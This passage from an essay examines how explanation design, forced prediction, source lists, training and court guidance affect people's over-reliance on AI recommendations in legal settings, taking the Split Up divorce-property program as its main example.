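The design is also harder to apply to a percentage. Arguing for and against each of thirteen possible figures would take 26 arguments, more than most people would read. A designer could pick three figures, say 50%, 60% and 70%, but her choice would suggest a range to the reader and might act as an anchor.

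Two-sided arguments also leave the reader to decide which side is stronger. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, shows how hard this can be with a trade secrets dispute in which the defendant had bribed an employee. The plaintiff relies on an earlier case that involved deception, and the defendant objects that he deceived nobody. The software offers the plaintiff two replies. One is that bribery can stand in for deception. The other is that the information in the earlier case was available elsewhere, a weakness for that plaintiff which cancels out the difference. The first reply is clearly better, since bribery and deception are both improper ways to get a secret. But the software displays the two side by side, and the user needs to know the law to choose between them.

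Bench-Capon's solution is to group the arguments by legal issue, so that an objection about how the defendant got the secret can be answered only by arguments about that. A program for divorce cases could likewise separate arguments about contributions from arguments about future needs. This would organize the arguments within each issue, but the hard question in a property case is how to weigh the issues against each other.

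### Editable arguments, labels and checks before release

Some designers let users change the argument itself. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns documents into a diagram of Toulmin's parts of an argument. A language model can propose additions, but they enter the diagram only when a person accepts them. The person can also mark any part as confirmed, questioned or rejected. A lawyer using a system like this on the husband's case could question the step from contributions to 65% without rejecting the facts or the statute.

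But the system has no slot for a claim value reason. It treats a claim as supported if it has facts, a warrant connecting them to the claim, and backing for the warrant. Split Up's explanation has all of these, so 65% would appear fully supported, as would 50%. The evaluation consisted of three worked scenarios and a study with four experts, which can't show whether people accept fewer wrong conclusions. Users might also approve the model's proposals as readily as they accept its answers.

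A much easier measure is to label general text as general. Under "Past contributions are rewarded", Split Up could add: "This rule applies to every couple. It does not show why the figure is 65%." Developers could do this in an afternoon, and the label would be true for every output. The closest evidence comes from *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which reports that people are less likely to over-rely on a wrong response if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording. However, such phrases express doubt about the answer, while the label describes the reasons, and users who see the same label every time may stop reading it.

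Developers can run the swap test before release to find where such labels belong. If a passage is identical under every output, they can write a claim value reason for it or mark it as general law. Publishing the results would also help courts and law firms that can't overwrite the program's output. When a language model writes the explanations, passing the test means little, so developers also need to rerun the model with changed facts.

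### Deciding first and checking evidence

Other measures change what the user has to do and leave the explanation as it is. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing", in which the user makes her own prediction before seeing the system's. For example, a judge would enter 50% and then see Split Up's 65%. She would have to explain the gap of 15 percentage points, and a sentence about contributions would help little because she had already considered them.

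Forcing designs have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they have reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations have in one-off decision tasks. But in research with 373 participants, three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They did worst with people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* adds that some researchers have found that forcing designs make the problem worse. The psychiatric result is discouraging for family law, where decisions also involve weighing many factors with no quick way to check the answer.

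Ghosh and colleagues tested milder prompts. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the work, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". They reduced it more than the "what if" questions did, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people who had no questions were more accurate overall than those asked about assumptions. The prompts didn't noticeably increase the mental effort of the tasks, but this trial gives little reason to think they work.

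Ghosh and colleagues also note that in earlier research, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found most frustrating. Deciding first has another drawback when the program is usually right, because people may stick to their own answers, as most did in the Eurovision experiment. A divorcing husband may also have no view to enter beyond what he hopes to get.

Making evidence easy to check looks more promising. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *Show me the evidence* cites research in which people over-relied less on a language model's answers when the answers listed their sources. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a similar finding, and adds that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions.

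But the source has to bear on the result, and section 79(4) doesn't help anyone choose between figures. Split Up could instead list the five most similar couples among its 103 judgments, with the percentage each husband received. If the program recommended 50% and four of the five husbands had received about 65%, the lawyer would quickly see the conflict.

Such a list would be claim-insensitive, because a program that picks cases by their facts would show the same five whatever figure it gave. That is an advantage here, since the reader can work out a rough answer from the list, just as she can from the rule about people born in Bermuda. If the program picked cases to match its figure, the list would pass the swap test but be much less useful.

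### What training can do

Designers aren't always willing to change their programs, so it would help if users could protect themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests teaching people what AI systems can and can't do, including that their explanations may be unfaithful or inconsistent, and describing a system's accuracy in terms ordinary people understand. For Split Up, that might mean telling a couple how often its figure was far from the judge's in the developers' tests, so that they could decide how much to rely on it.

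Lessons can raise people's scores on measures of AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took a lesson in which they played a language model being trained. They then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations, so the role-play had no clear advantage in reducing trust. Literacy scores also don't measure whether people accept wrong answers, and someone who knows how a language model works can still accept a wrong figure for a property settlement.

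Two of the legal experiments described earlier included training, but neither shows whether it helped people reject wrong advice. The JudgeGPT trial didn't measure how often participants accepted wrong advice, and the law students in the Los Angeles study all had the same training.

Experience in the subject seems to help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without reasons, the tutors gave a wrong answer 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the suggestion came with written reasoning alone, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Family lawyers might likewise do better than their clients but still accept many mistakes.

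To give lawyers practice in spotting a program's mistakes, a trainer could give them 20 old cases, let them accept or change the program's figure, and then reveal what the judge awarded. The danger is under-reliance, where lawyers reject advice that was right. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to human advice even when the AI is usually better. If a program is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the training leads a lawyer to reject ten more of its recommendations without helping her choose which, then on average eight of those ten will have been right. The practice cases would therefore need to include the program's successes in realistic proportion, and the trainer should score lawyers both on accepting wrong advice and on rejecting right advice.

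Official guidance mostly concerns accuracy and responsibility. Guidance issued by the judiciary of England and Wales in December 2023 makes judges personally responsible for material that goes out in their name and recommends against using AI chatbots for legal analysis. The Supreme Court of New South Wales has stricter guidelines, which took effect in February 2025 and bar its judges from using generative AI to formulate their reasons. Brazil's Resolution 615 relies on human supervision instead. For American lawyers, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 calls for a reasonable understanding of a tool's limits and as much checking as the tool and the task require. Mediators have less guidance. The Model Standards of Conduct that three American organisations adopted for them in 2005 predate these tools but require that the parties make free and informed choices. A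 mediator could reasonably take that to mean explaining where a figure came from and how often such figures are wrong.

Of these, the New South Wales rule comes closest to stopping a judge from adopting a program's reasons. But it wouldn't cover Split Up, which displays sentences that experts wrote in advance, and it doesn't bind the federal judges who divide property on divorce. A lawyer who followed the American Bar Association's advice would look up section 79(4) and confirm that it exists and applies, but would learn nothing about the 65%.

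### A question to teach

Lawyers, mediators and couples could learn to check whether an explanation would read the same if the answer were different. They can do this without access to the program, by replacing the figure with another and rereading the explanation. A trainer could contrast "Past contributions are rewarded" with the Los Angeles assistant's explanation that quoted the date of a debtor's last payment.

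Users would also need to learn what the answers mean. If the text would read the same for a different figure, it usually gives no reason to prefer this one, though this one may still be right. The list of similar couples is an exception, because the reader can compare it with the figure. If the text would have to change, the reader still needs to check whether it is true. With a language model, she should also ask for the best case for a different figure and see whether that case is weaker.

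None of the trials described here taught the question, so it should be treated as untested. The closest was the "what if" prompt in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, which had people imagine a change to the plan rather than to the answer. The group given that prompt had the highest rate of over-reliance of the four, though not significantly higher than the group given no prompt. A trial of the question should count how many right figures people accept as well as how many wrong ones they reject, because a lesson that only made people more suspicious of everything would lower the first count and raise the second.
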